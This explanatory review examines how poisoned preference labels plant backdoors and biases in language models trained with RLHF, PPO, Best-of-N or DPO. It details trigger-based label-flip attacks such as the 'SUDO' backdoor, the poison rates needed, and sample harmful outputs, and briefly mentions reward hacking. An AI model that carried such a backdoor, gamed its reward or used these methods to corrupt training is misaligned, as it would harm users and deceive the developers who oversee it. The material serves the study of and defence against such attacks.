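# How well small-scale RLHF and DPO experiments predict preference poisoning in production training

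## What is a preference poisoning experiment?

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. Developers of chat assistants collect this data by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they choose. Contractors and crowdworkers do much of the choosing, and some developers also train on public datasets, so an attacker could plausibly gain control of a share of the labels. In a preference poisoning experiment, researchers simulate this attack by corrupting a known fraction of a comparison dataset (the poison rate), training a model on the result and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

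Most published experiments use models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two widely repeated findings from these experiments are that reinforcement learning dilutes poisoned labels and that a simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), is more vulnerable to poisoning. Both findings concern particular steps of a training recipe.

### From a prompt to a trained model

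A model fresh from pretraining has learned only to continue internet text. Given the prompt "My neighbour is on holiday. How do I get onto her wifi without asking?", it may well follow the question with more forum chatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, a large pretrained model named George W. Bush and then produced unrelated text about gambling law and calendar trivia.

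The standard recipe for turning such a model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good answers written by contractors. For the wifi prompt, a contractor might write, "I can't help you get into her network, but you could text her and ask for the guest password." InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step.

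Next, the model produces two responses to the wifi prompt, say a polite refusal and a list of likely passwords to try, and an annotator marks the better one. The stored record contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced HH-RLHF, the dataset that most poisoning studies use. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts and judged the responses. In the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful response, which training then treats as the rejected one. The first batch held 42,000 of these comparisons.

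The next step distils these records into a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer. The training rule rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical account of paired comparisons, in which the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the gap between the two scores. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward model's score, the loss is

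$$\mathcal{L}_{RM} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score gap of zero corresponds to a 50% chance that people prefer either response, and a gap of 2 to an 88% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. With a gap of 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the label favors the higher-scoring response and about 2.13 if the label is reversed. Training then moves the scores towards the reversed label, because the loss formula treats honest and dishonest labels the same way.

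Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model itself, now called the policy. The policy writes fresh responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person judges these responses. In InstructGPT the 31,000 prompts for this step carried no human labels at all. PPO maximises

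$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has drifted from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Training subtracts $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from each response's score. If the policy is twenty times more likely than the reference model to give a response, then at β = 0.1 that response loses about 0.3 points of reward. The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

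### The route without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They began from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, which is expensive to compute, is the same for every response to a given prompt. It therefore drops out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry loss needs only that difference. Putting the expression into the loss yields the DPO loss:

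$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r$, which is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ written as a difference, replaces the reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit reward if the policy is more likely to give it than the reference model was. For the wifi prompt, DPO samples no new responses. It raises the probability of the recorded refusal relative to the recorded password list, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

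In theory, PPO and DPO aim at the same policy. PPO trains the policy on responses it generates during training, which a reward model scores, while DPO trains it on a fixed set of preference pairs. A corrupted pair therefore affects a DPO policy directly, but affects a PPO policy only through the reward model.

### What the attacker controls

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) introduced the threat model that later studies build on. The attacker is an annotator in a pipeline like Anthropic's, who writes prompts and labels pairs of responses but does not write the responses. During PPO the attacker has even less control, because the policy generates the responses and the reward model scores them. A poisoned label can change the final model only if the reward model learns from it and the policy then produces the bad behaviour often enough for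 the reward model to reinforce it.

Rando and Tramèr also assume that the attacker's prompts are reused during PPO. This holds for Bai and colleagues, who reused the prompts from their comparison data along with a larger set generated by a language model. It fits InstructGPT less well, because its PPO prompts came only from users of OpenAI's API, while some of its reward model prompts came from labellers. In such a pipeline, a phrase that an annotator planted in the comparisons might never appear in the reinforcement learning stage.

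Studies also differ in how much control the attacker has over the data and in what the attack is meant to achieve. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes label-flip attacks, which change labels on existing comparisons, from data-injection attacks, which add new comparisons. An attacker who can inject data may also write the responses, as a supplier of a ready-made dataset could. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the injected comparisons train a model to mention a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment, a goal unrelated to refusals. The poison rate needed in one of these designs is a poor guide to the rate needed in another.

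The most common design is the label-flip backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase, the trigger, is in the prompt. To simulate one, researchers take a fraction of the stored comparisons, add the trigger to each prompt and swap the chosen and rejected responses. In the wifi example, the password list becomes the preferred response when the trigger is present, while the refusal remains the preferred response without it. The attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger because a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts would soon attract attention.

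Plain label flipping swaps the labels and leaves the prompt alone. It is much less efficient than a backdoor because a flipped label on an ordinary prompt competes with thousands of honest labels on similar prompts, whereas no honest label contradicts a flipped label on a prompt with the trigger. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared the two attacks on Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using DPO. Randomly chosen backdoor examples did more damage than plain flips selected for their influence on training. Even the selected flips had to cover 25% of the data to match random plain flips covering 50%. A handful of dishonest annotators could not supply that share, so the low poison rates in this literature mostly describe backdoors.

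### Three ways to measure success

One way to measure the effect of poisoning is to test only the reward model. Researchers add the trigger to test prompts and count how often the reward model still scores the harmless response higher. For Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter reward model, this accuracy was 73.3% without poisoning and 42.5% when 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, were poisoned, so the poisoned model scored the harmful response higher more often than not. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have detected the poisoning.

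Another way to measure poisoning is to grade the finished policy's responses with a clean reward model, one trained on unpoisoned data. Rando and Tramèr generated responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then removed the trigger before scoring so that only the responses could differ. By this measure, the backdoor worked at a poison rate of 5% but not at 4%. The scores are continuous and have no natural cut-off, so researchers have to decide how large a drop counts as success. The measure is also rough, since a clean reward model of the same size agreed with the human labels on only 73% of test pairs.

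Pathmanathan and colleagues scored responses to 200 prompts with a clean reward model and with GPT-4, which rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. They report that the two measures are consistent, which is broadly true. But in their random-poisoning runs on Llama 2 7B at four epochs (passes through the data), raising the poison rate from 4% to 5% increased the clean reward model's poison score from 3.09 to 3.61, while GPT-4's rating fell from 3.48 to 2.93. With 200 prompts and two imperfect judges, a difference of one percentage point in the poison rate is probably near the limit of what this kind of test can detect.

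The most direct measurement is the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, computed it on 250 harmful requests by checking whether each response complied. This rate treats all compliance alike. One response counted as a success even though it only offered to help and contained no harmful content. The paper therefore also reports clean reward model scores, which tend to fall as a harmful answer becomes more detailed. In some of its PPO runs, models with similar attack success rates differed clearly in how harmful their responses were.

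A "threshold" poison rate therefore means little unless we know which effect it refers to. With the same data and the same attack, Rando and Tramèr's study supports a threshold of 0.5% for corrupting the reward model and 5% for corrupting the policy.

DPO has no separate reward model to test, but a similar gap can appear between the policy's preferences on the training pairs and what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran DPO with 10% poisoned pairs meant to make a model speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. They measured how often the model gave the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative on the poisoned training pairs. This rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On new prompts about AI, however, the attack success rate was 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

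Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains on the relative probability of two responses and does not directly maximise the probability of the poisoned one. That seems at least partly right, because any particular long answer has a minuscule probability and can become more likely than its rival without the model usually giving answers of that kind. However, their preference figures come from training pairs and their success rates from unseen prompts, so part of the gap may be a failure to generalise.

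### From the laboratory to production

Pathmanathan and colleagues used a setup fairly typical of the field. They trained models of 7 billion parameters on a single public dataset of 42,537 comparisons, with β at 0.1, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Commercial training differs on most of these points, and it now combines preference training with other stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Bai and colleagues, who worked with models of up to 52 billion parameters, warned in 2022 that naive extrapolation from small models could lead alignment research to wrong conclusions. They were writing about the effect of RLHF on general abilities, but the same concern is fair to raise about poisoning.

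The poison rate an attacker needs in an academic experiment could depend on the sizes of the policy and reward model, the length of the training run, the strength of the KL penalty, the use of old comparisons collected from other models, the use of adapters such as LoRA, and the absence of label checks. Production training may differ in each of these, and the differences could make the attack easier or harder.

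## Does reinforcement learning dilute poisoned labels?

The idea that reinforcement learning dilutes poisoned labels comes mainly from Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor corrupted reward models at a poison rate of 0.5% but reached the final language model only at 5%. They called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack. Three other studies ran poisoned comparisons through a full training pipeline, with different goals and recipes. In many of their experiments, the attacker's pattern reached the final model at lower poison rates or grew during reinforcement learning.

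### A tenfold gap between reward model and policy

Rando and Tramèr started with SFT of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on the chosen responses from both halves of HH-RLHF. For the reward model and PPO they used only the harmlessness half, about 42,500 comparisons. They planted a label-flip backdoor in a random share of these, with the word "SUDO" as the trigger. For simplicity they also left the poisoned examples in the SFT data, but they report that the attack works when the SFT data is clean too.

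They tested the reward models on about 2,200 held-out comparisons with the trigger added. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each reward model still scored the harmless response higher.

| Poison rate | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
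| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The larger reward model was about as easy to corrupt as the smaller one. Raising the poison rate above 5% gained the attacker almost nothing by this measure. Higher poison rates also made the reward models more confident in their mistakes. Reward models that more clearly favoured the harmless response without the trigger also tended to favour the harmful response more clearly with it.

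PPO then trained policies of both sizes for one epoch, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model each time. The 5% threshold held for both sizes, and the backdoor was stronger at 10%. In one test prompt, a user who worked in a clothing shop wanted to steal from it. With the trigger added, the unpoisoned models replied "Sorry, what?" and the smaller model trained with 4% poisoning replied "Please don't do that." At 5%, the larger model recommended "wearing them and walking out of the store", while the smaller one produced a looping list of parts of the shop not to steal from. The smaller model answered "Steal them!" at 10%.

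The 7-billion-parameter reward model was almost as badly corrupted at 4% poisoning as at 5%, so its accuracy does not explain why the policy changed between those rates. Rando and Tramèr note that extra poison makes the reward model more confident and puts more triggered prompts into the PPO stage, which gives the policy more chances to produce a harmful answer and collect the reward. Neither effect should jump sharply between 4% and 5%. A tipping point is plausible, because once the policy starts giving harmful answers to triggered prompts, the rewards make such answers more common. The test is too small to locate the boundary exactly.

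### What moved the threshold

At a 3% poison rate, one epoch of PPO failed to install the backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's 7-billion-parameter model, but two epochs succeeded. The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%, even though the policy had trained on more triggered prompts in total (roughly 2,550 against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr infer that the poison rate matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts. The reward model probably explains part of the difference, since it was less corrupted at 3% than at 5%.

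Concentrating the poison on one topic also reduced the amount needed. When the poisoned comparisons all concerned murder, 3% was enough in a single epoch. The resulting model misbehaved much less on other harmful requests. A universal backdoor, which works for any harmful request, seems to need more poison than a narrow one.

Rando and Tramèr suspected that training for harmlessness alone might teach the model simply to avoid answering, which would hide the backdoor. Adding the helpfulness data to the reward model and PPO stages did not make the backdoor generalise any better. They also tried poisoning the comparisons with the widest gap between the harmless and harmful response, instead of random ones. This lowered the reward model's accuracy less than random poisoning did at 0.5% (49.1% against 42.5%) and more at 3% (29.0% against 38.2%), so they judged the two methods about equal.

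In one ablation, Rando and Tramèr trained 7-billion-parameter models with SFT alone, without reinforcement learning, on data with 5% and 10% poison, the rates at which the attack succeeds with PPO. The trigger did not elicit harmful answers to new prompts in these models. They conclude that PPO spreads the backdoor from the poisoned prompts to harmful requests in general.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that PPO is much more robust to poisoning than methods built on SFT, but one of their own results complicates this. They cite earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a model during SFT. That attack aimed at specific behaviours, such as negative remarks about a chosen entity. For the universal backdoor they wanted, SFT alone failed at poisoning rates where PPO succeeded.

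### Why the policy held out

Rando and Tramèr explain the gap partly by the two-stage structure of RLHF, in which the policy is rewarded for a harmful answer only if it happens to write one. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates poisoned labels for the same reason it tolerates frequent disagreement among honest annotators. This second explanation fits their data less well, because the reward model, which learns from the labels, was corrupted at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

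The lack of variety in the answers from Rando and Tramèr's trained policies may matter too. They print responses to eight sample prompts, and the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model answered six of them with "Sorry, what?" A policy that gives the same reply to most prompts rarely produces harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. A policy whose answers still varied might learn the backdoor at a lower poison rate.

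The same samples cast doubt on how well the backdoor was hidden. As the poison rate rose, the clean reward model continued to score responses to prompts without the trigger as equally harmless. But without the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter model trained at a 10% poison rate answered all eight sample prompts with an ellipsis. An ellipsis is harmless, so it can score well, but users would soon notice that something was wrong.

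Rando and Tramèr acknowledge these problems and call RLHF "a brittle process". To get usable text, they added examples of degenerate output to the reward model's training data as rejected responses, and they adjusted the KL coefficient and the number of training iterations. Some outputs were still poor. The 5% figure therefore comes from settings they tuned by hand, and it might differ under other settings.

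Rando and Tramèr could not run the whole RLHF process. The responses in HH-RLHF came from Anthropic's models, so the attacker could not choose prompts to suit the Llama models under attack, and Rando and Tramèr warn that the dynamics might differ if the data were collected during training. They also assume that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the attacker's prompts. Sanderson and colleagues make the second assumption too, and use one poisoned dataset for both stages.

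### Changing what a model mentions

*Best-of-Venom* poisoned an 11-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, both versions of Google's FLAN-T5, to make the policy mention a chosen entity favourably or unfavourably. It replaced PPO with a simpler method, Best-of-N. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and supervised training taught the policy to produce the highest-scoring response.

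Best-of-N can quickly make a rare pattern common. If one response in twenty contains the pattern, at least one of 32 samples will contain it about 81% of the time. A reward model that reliably scores responses with the pattern higher will then select it for most prompts, and the next round of training will make it common. Best-of-N also has no explicit KL penalty to slow this.

Google's PaLM 2 language model wrote the responses in the injected comparisons, so this attacker has more power than a dishonest annotator. The researchers added 2,000 comparisons to the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, which they count as 4.6% of the dataset. They also put 1,000 of the poisoned responses into the SFT data, where they made up 2.3%. In a second dataset, whose preferences come from Reddit votes, they poisoned 1% of the comparisons and 5.1% of the SFT data.

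The researchers tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers by the end, and 18 attacks met this standard. Reinforcement learning amplified the poison in the Coca-Cola attack on HH-RLHF, where the share of answers with a favourable mention of the brand rose from 7.9% after SFT to 55.5% after one round, 97.4% after two and 99.9% after three.

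Eleven of the twelve attacks promoting favourable mentions succeeded, against seven of the twelve promoting unfavourable ones. One reason may be that poison promoting criticism had a stronger initial preference to overcome. Before poisoning, the HH-RLHF reward model scored a response with an unfavourable mention above the original chosen response only 13.9% of the time, against 30.5% for a favourable mention.

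Some of the failures in *Best-of-Venom* resemble what Rando and Tramèr saw. On the Reddit data, the poisoned reward model preferred a hostile mention of Shell to the original chosen response in 91.6% of test comparisons, but such mentions fell from 5.3% of answers after SFT to 3.0% after three rounds of reinforcement learning. With one exception, the successful attacks had a reward model that preferred the poisoned response at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the SFT model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of answers.

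The poisoned SFT data probably caused much of the amplification, because it taught the policy to write the answers that the reward model would later score highly. To test poisoning only the policy's data, the researchers used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned policy's answers. It selected few answers with the mentions the attacker wanted until most of the candidates contained them. The researchers did not continue training on those selections, so this only simulates a defence. Still, it suggests that the amplification depends on poison in both stages, which an annotator who only labels comparisons could not easily arrange.

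### Changing how long a model's answers are

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained with PPO and let the attacker only flip labels. The attacker wants longer answers, which raise costs because many providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). They trained the first version of LLaMA 7B using only the harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and ran PPO for one epoch.

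RankPoison, the selection method used by Wang and colleagues, flips labels on comparisons in which the longer response lost. It avoids flips that would most disturb how the reward model scores harm and favours pairs with the largest difference in length. The attacker needs access to the whole dataset and, in the main version, a clean reward model, and is therefore stronger than a typical annotator. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also flipped labels at random within the same group of comparisons.

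At a poison rate of 5%, RankPoison raised the average answer length from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73.1% of the answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's answer to the same prompt. With random flips, the average was 74 tokens and 57.1% of the answers were longer. The unpoisoned model gave harmful answers 7.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 13.7% after random flips, so RankPoison was also less conspicuous than random flipping.

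The reward model changed only modestly. It scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of test comparisons, up from 41.5%, so it had merely stopped favoring short answers. The policy trained against it still wrote answers that were 36% longer. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, by contrast, the reward model's scoring of harmful answers reversed, but the policy did not change until the poison rate reached 5%.

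The likely reason is that some of the policy's sampled answers are always longer than others, so PPO always has long answers to reinforce. A policy trained to refuse harmful requests rarely writes a harmful answer, so PPO has few of them to reinforce. An experiment with another stylistic goal is consistent with this explanation. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favour of responses with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the trained model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

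The length attack also worked on other models and data, though not equally well. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the average answer grew from 68 to 85 tokens. With the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, it grew from 42 to 55 tokens. Random flips on that data changed neither the reward model's preference for length nor the length of answers. They failed before reinforcement learning began, so their failure is not evidence of dilution.

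In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a corrupted reward model left the policy almost unchanged. The backdoor was meant to lengthen answers only when a question began with "How". With randomly flipped labels, the reward model preferred the longer response to such questions in 58.6% of comparisons, up from 32.9%, but the policy's answers grew only from 65 to 67 tokens. RankPoison raised the reward model's preference slightly further, to 64.8%, and the answers grew to 81 tokens. However, answers to other questions also grew, from 62 to 71 tokens, so the effect was not well confined to "How" questions.

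The RankPoison experiments, like Rando and Tramèr's, showed that the attack needs a minimum poison rate. At 1%, neither RankPoison nor random label flips lengthened answers, and RankPoison needed 3%. The reward model's test results also predicted the policy's behavior poorly. Among poisoned reward models trained for one, two and three epochs, the one-epoch model had the strongest preference for length but led to the shortest answers after PPO.

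### A harmful backdoor at 1%

Backdoors that unlock harmful answers may not always need as much poisoned data as Rando and Tramèr found. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor triggered by angry language in violent requests, so an angry user gets harmful advice without typing a secret word. Most of their experiments use DPO, but they also tested the backdoor with PPO on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, using reward models trained on the same poisoned HH-RLHF data. They included the SUDO trigger for comparison.

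Under PPO with a 1% poison rate, the SUDO backdoor led to harmful answers on 62.5% of triggered violent prompts for Gemma and 62.3% for Llama, as judged by GPT-4.1. Angry triggers succeeded on 60.0% and 63.2%, and angry phrases absent from the poisoned data succeeded on 57.3% and 65.5%. In the equivalent DPO runs, SUDO succeeded on 67.5% and 66.0%, and Dutta and colleagues read the slight drop under PPO as a sign that DPO is more susceptible. The pattern was less consistent at a 10% poison rate, where SUDO succeeded slightly more often under PPO than under DPO for Gemma (70.1% against 68.0%) but less often for Llama (70.3% against 80.0%).

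SUDO's 62% success rate at 1% poisoning appears to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who found no effect at 4%. But Dutta and colleagues put all their poison in violent prompts and measured attack success on the same kind of prompt, so their attack is closer to the murder experiment than to the universal backdoor. They also counted harmful answers directly, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for a fall in the clean reward model's scores.

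A more important difference is how readily the models complied without the trigger. Dutta and colleagues also tested the SUDO models on violent prompts that contained angry phrases but no SUDO. The models had never trained on the angry triggers, yet at 1% poison Gemma still gave harmful answers to 42.0% of the prompts and Llama to 43.7%. Anger may raise compliance a little by itself, but these figures suggest that the SUDO trigger added only about 20 percentage points, so much of the 62% may be compliance the models would have shown anyway. Consistent with this, increasing the poison tenfold raised SUDO's success by only about eight points.

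The PPO comparison has no unpoisoned model as a baseline. Dutta and colleagues report unintended harm of between 22% and 24% for these models at 1% poison, but only 50 of the 200 prompts in that test are violent requests without a trigger. The other 150 are ordinary helpful prompts. If most of the harmful answers came from the 50 violent prompts, the models complied with most violent requests that had no trigger. *GREAT* is therefore decent evidence that a narrow backdoor can pass through PPO at 1% poison, but weak evidence of how strong that backdoor is.

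### What dilution amounts to

The four studies used different goals, attackers and recipes. This table sets their main results side by side.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Reinforcement learning | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Comply with any harmful request after a trigger | PPO, one epoch | 5% | Backdoor appears; none at 4% |
| *Best-of-Venom* | Mention an entity favourably | Best-of-N, three rounds | 1% or 4.6%, plus SFT data | 11 of 12 attacks succeed |
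| *Best-of-Venom* | Mention an entity unfavourably | Best-of-N, three rounds | 1% or 4.6%, plus SFT data | 7 of 12 attacks succeed |
| Wang and colleagues | Write longer answers | PPO, one epoch | 5%, selected | 63 tokens become 86; minimum rate 3% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Comply with violent requests after a trigger | PPO | 1% | About 62% harmful, against about 43% without the trained trigger |

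Changes of style and favourable mentions seem the easiest goals to carry through reinforcement learning, unfavourable mentions harder, and compliance with every kind of harmful request the hardest. This order makes sense if success depends mainly on how often the policy already produces what the attacker wants. The studies are hard to compare, though, because *Best-of-Venom* gave the attacker control of the responses and the SFT data, Wang and colleagues let the attacker choose the best labels to flip, and each study defined success in its own way. The comparison between favourable and unfavourable mentions is the most reliable because both experiments used the same recipe.

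In these experiments, more reinforcement learning mostly strengthened the effects of poisoned labels instead of diluting them. With 3% of the data poisoned, two epochs of PPO installed a backdoor but one did not. Wang and colleagues found that training for more than one PPO epoch made answers even longer but also less harmful, so the attack became harder to notice. In *Best-of-Venom*, favourable mentions rose with every round on HH-RLHF, although some of the unfavourable mentions on the Reddit data faded.

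Even when a policy comes out clean after one epoch, its reward model may still prefer harmful answers to triggered prompts, so a developer who trains longer against it could end up with the backdoor. Rando and Tramèr did find resistance to poisoning, but only as a higher threshold for one ambitious goal in one hand-tuned recipe. Poisoning 5% of Rando and Tramèr's dataset would require corrupting about 2,100 comparisons, which they consider likely impractical. Poisoning 1% of the same dataset, the rate Dutta and colleagues used for a narrower goal, would require about 425.

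## How do the KL penalty and the reference model affect whether a backdoor carries over?

A poisoned reward model can score harmful answers above refusals on triggered prompts while the policy trained against it still refuses. One possible reason is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from giving any response more often than the reference model would. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* derives exactly how much a flipped label shifts the training of a reward model, but it offers no matching guarantee for the finished policy, which also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm and the KL penalty. The effect on the policy can be calculated exactly in the idealised case where training reaches the best possible policy.

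### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives response $y$. The PPO objective is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The derivation of DPO started from the exact solution to this objective, which reweights the reference model by reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

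To see why no other policy does better, rearrange the solution to get $r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. Substituting that into $J$ makes the reference model's terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward responses. Dividing the formula for a harmful answer by the formula for a refusal shows how strong the tilt is:

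$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{harmful})}{\pi^*(\text{refusal})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refusal})}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward gap, or how much higher the reward model scores the harmful answer. Suppose a triggered prompt has only two possible answers, one of them harmful, and the poisoned reward model scores the harmful one 2 points higher. The table shows how often the best policy gives the harmful answer under two reference models. One gives it once in 10,000 tries, and the other gives it 10% of the time, as a model trained on poisoned SFT data might.

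| β | Reference model gives it 0.01% of the time | Reference model gives it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 99% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The harmful answer becomes as likely as the refusal when the reward gap equals β times the natural logarithm of the starting odds against the harmful answer. The required gap is 9.2β if that answer starts at a probability of 0.01%, but only 2.2β if it starts at 10%. An attacker who can raise the starting probability therefore needs to corrupt the reward model much less.

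A strong penalty also preserves whatever bad behaviour the reference model already has. Suppose a reference model with a working backdoor gives the harmful answer 90% of the time on triggered prompts, and it is trained on those prompts with a clean reward model that scores the refusal 2 points higher. The best policy still gives the harmful answer 55% of the time at β = 1, but only about 1% of the time at β = 0.3. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the general point that if the reference model gives bad outputs any probability, the best policy does too, and pushing that probability lower reduces the objective.

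*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. In one setting, training was reducing reward hacking, where the model earns reward without properly solving the task. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper calls the KL penalty "not a free defense" because it helps only if the original model's mix of behaviours is better than the one training would reach.

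### The policy has to write the answer first

The formula describes the policy after training has converged and the policy has tried every response. PPO learns only from the responses it samples. The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF contains 42,537 comparisons, so poisoning 5% of them yields about 2,100 triggered prompts per epoch. If the policy writes one response to each and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, one epoch produces about 0.2 harmful answers on average. Roughly four runs in five would contain none, and in those runs the reward for harmful answers has no effect, however small β is. A policy that starts with a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer would produce more than 200.

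This barrier depends on the poison rate multiplied by the starting probability. At a 0.5% poison rate there are about 210 triggered prompts, so the policy would need a starting probability of roughly 0.5% to produce one harmful answer per epoch. This fits the pattern that length and style attacks, whose target behaviour is already common, carry over through PPO more easily than universal jailbreaks.

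The two-response picture probably overstates the barrier. Real answers range from firm refusals to detailed help, and a poisoned reward model may score a slightly compliant answer above a refusal, which would let PPO move gradually toward compliance. The policy also uses the same weights for all triggered prompts, so rewarding an answer to one makes similar answers to the others more likely.

Sampling more responses also weakens the barrier. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), whose code Rando and Tramèr built on, sampled two responses per prompt for at least three epochs. With 2,100 triggered prompts, that would produce about 1.3 harmful answers instead of 0.2. This estimate leaves out the paper's raised sampling temperature, which makes rare responses more common. Commercial runs that sample more responses per prompt would be more exposed in this respect.

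The KL penalty affects the exploration barrier. In a sweep on a 1-billion-parameter model, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference model but reduced exploration. The penalty applies equally to every departure from the reference model, so it discourages harmless new answers as much as harmful ones.

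### β depends on the reward scale

The best policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A β of 0.1 may therefore be a weaker or stronger penalty in one study than in another. The Bradley-Terry loss gives reward scores a rough unit, since a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference, but a reward model's confidence still varies with its size, data and training time.

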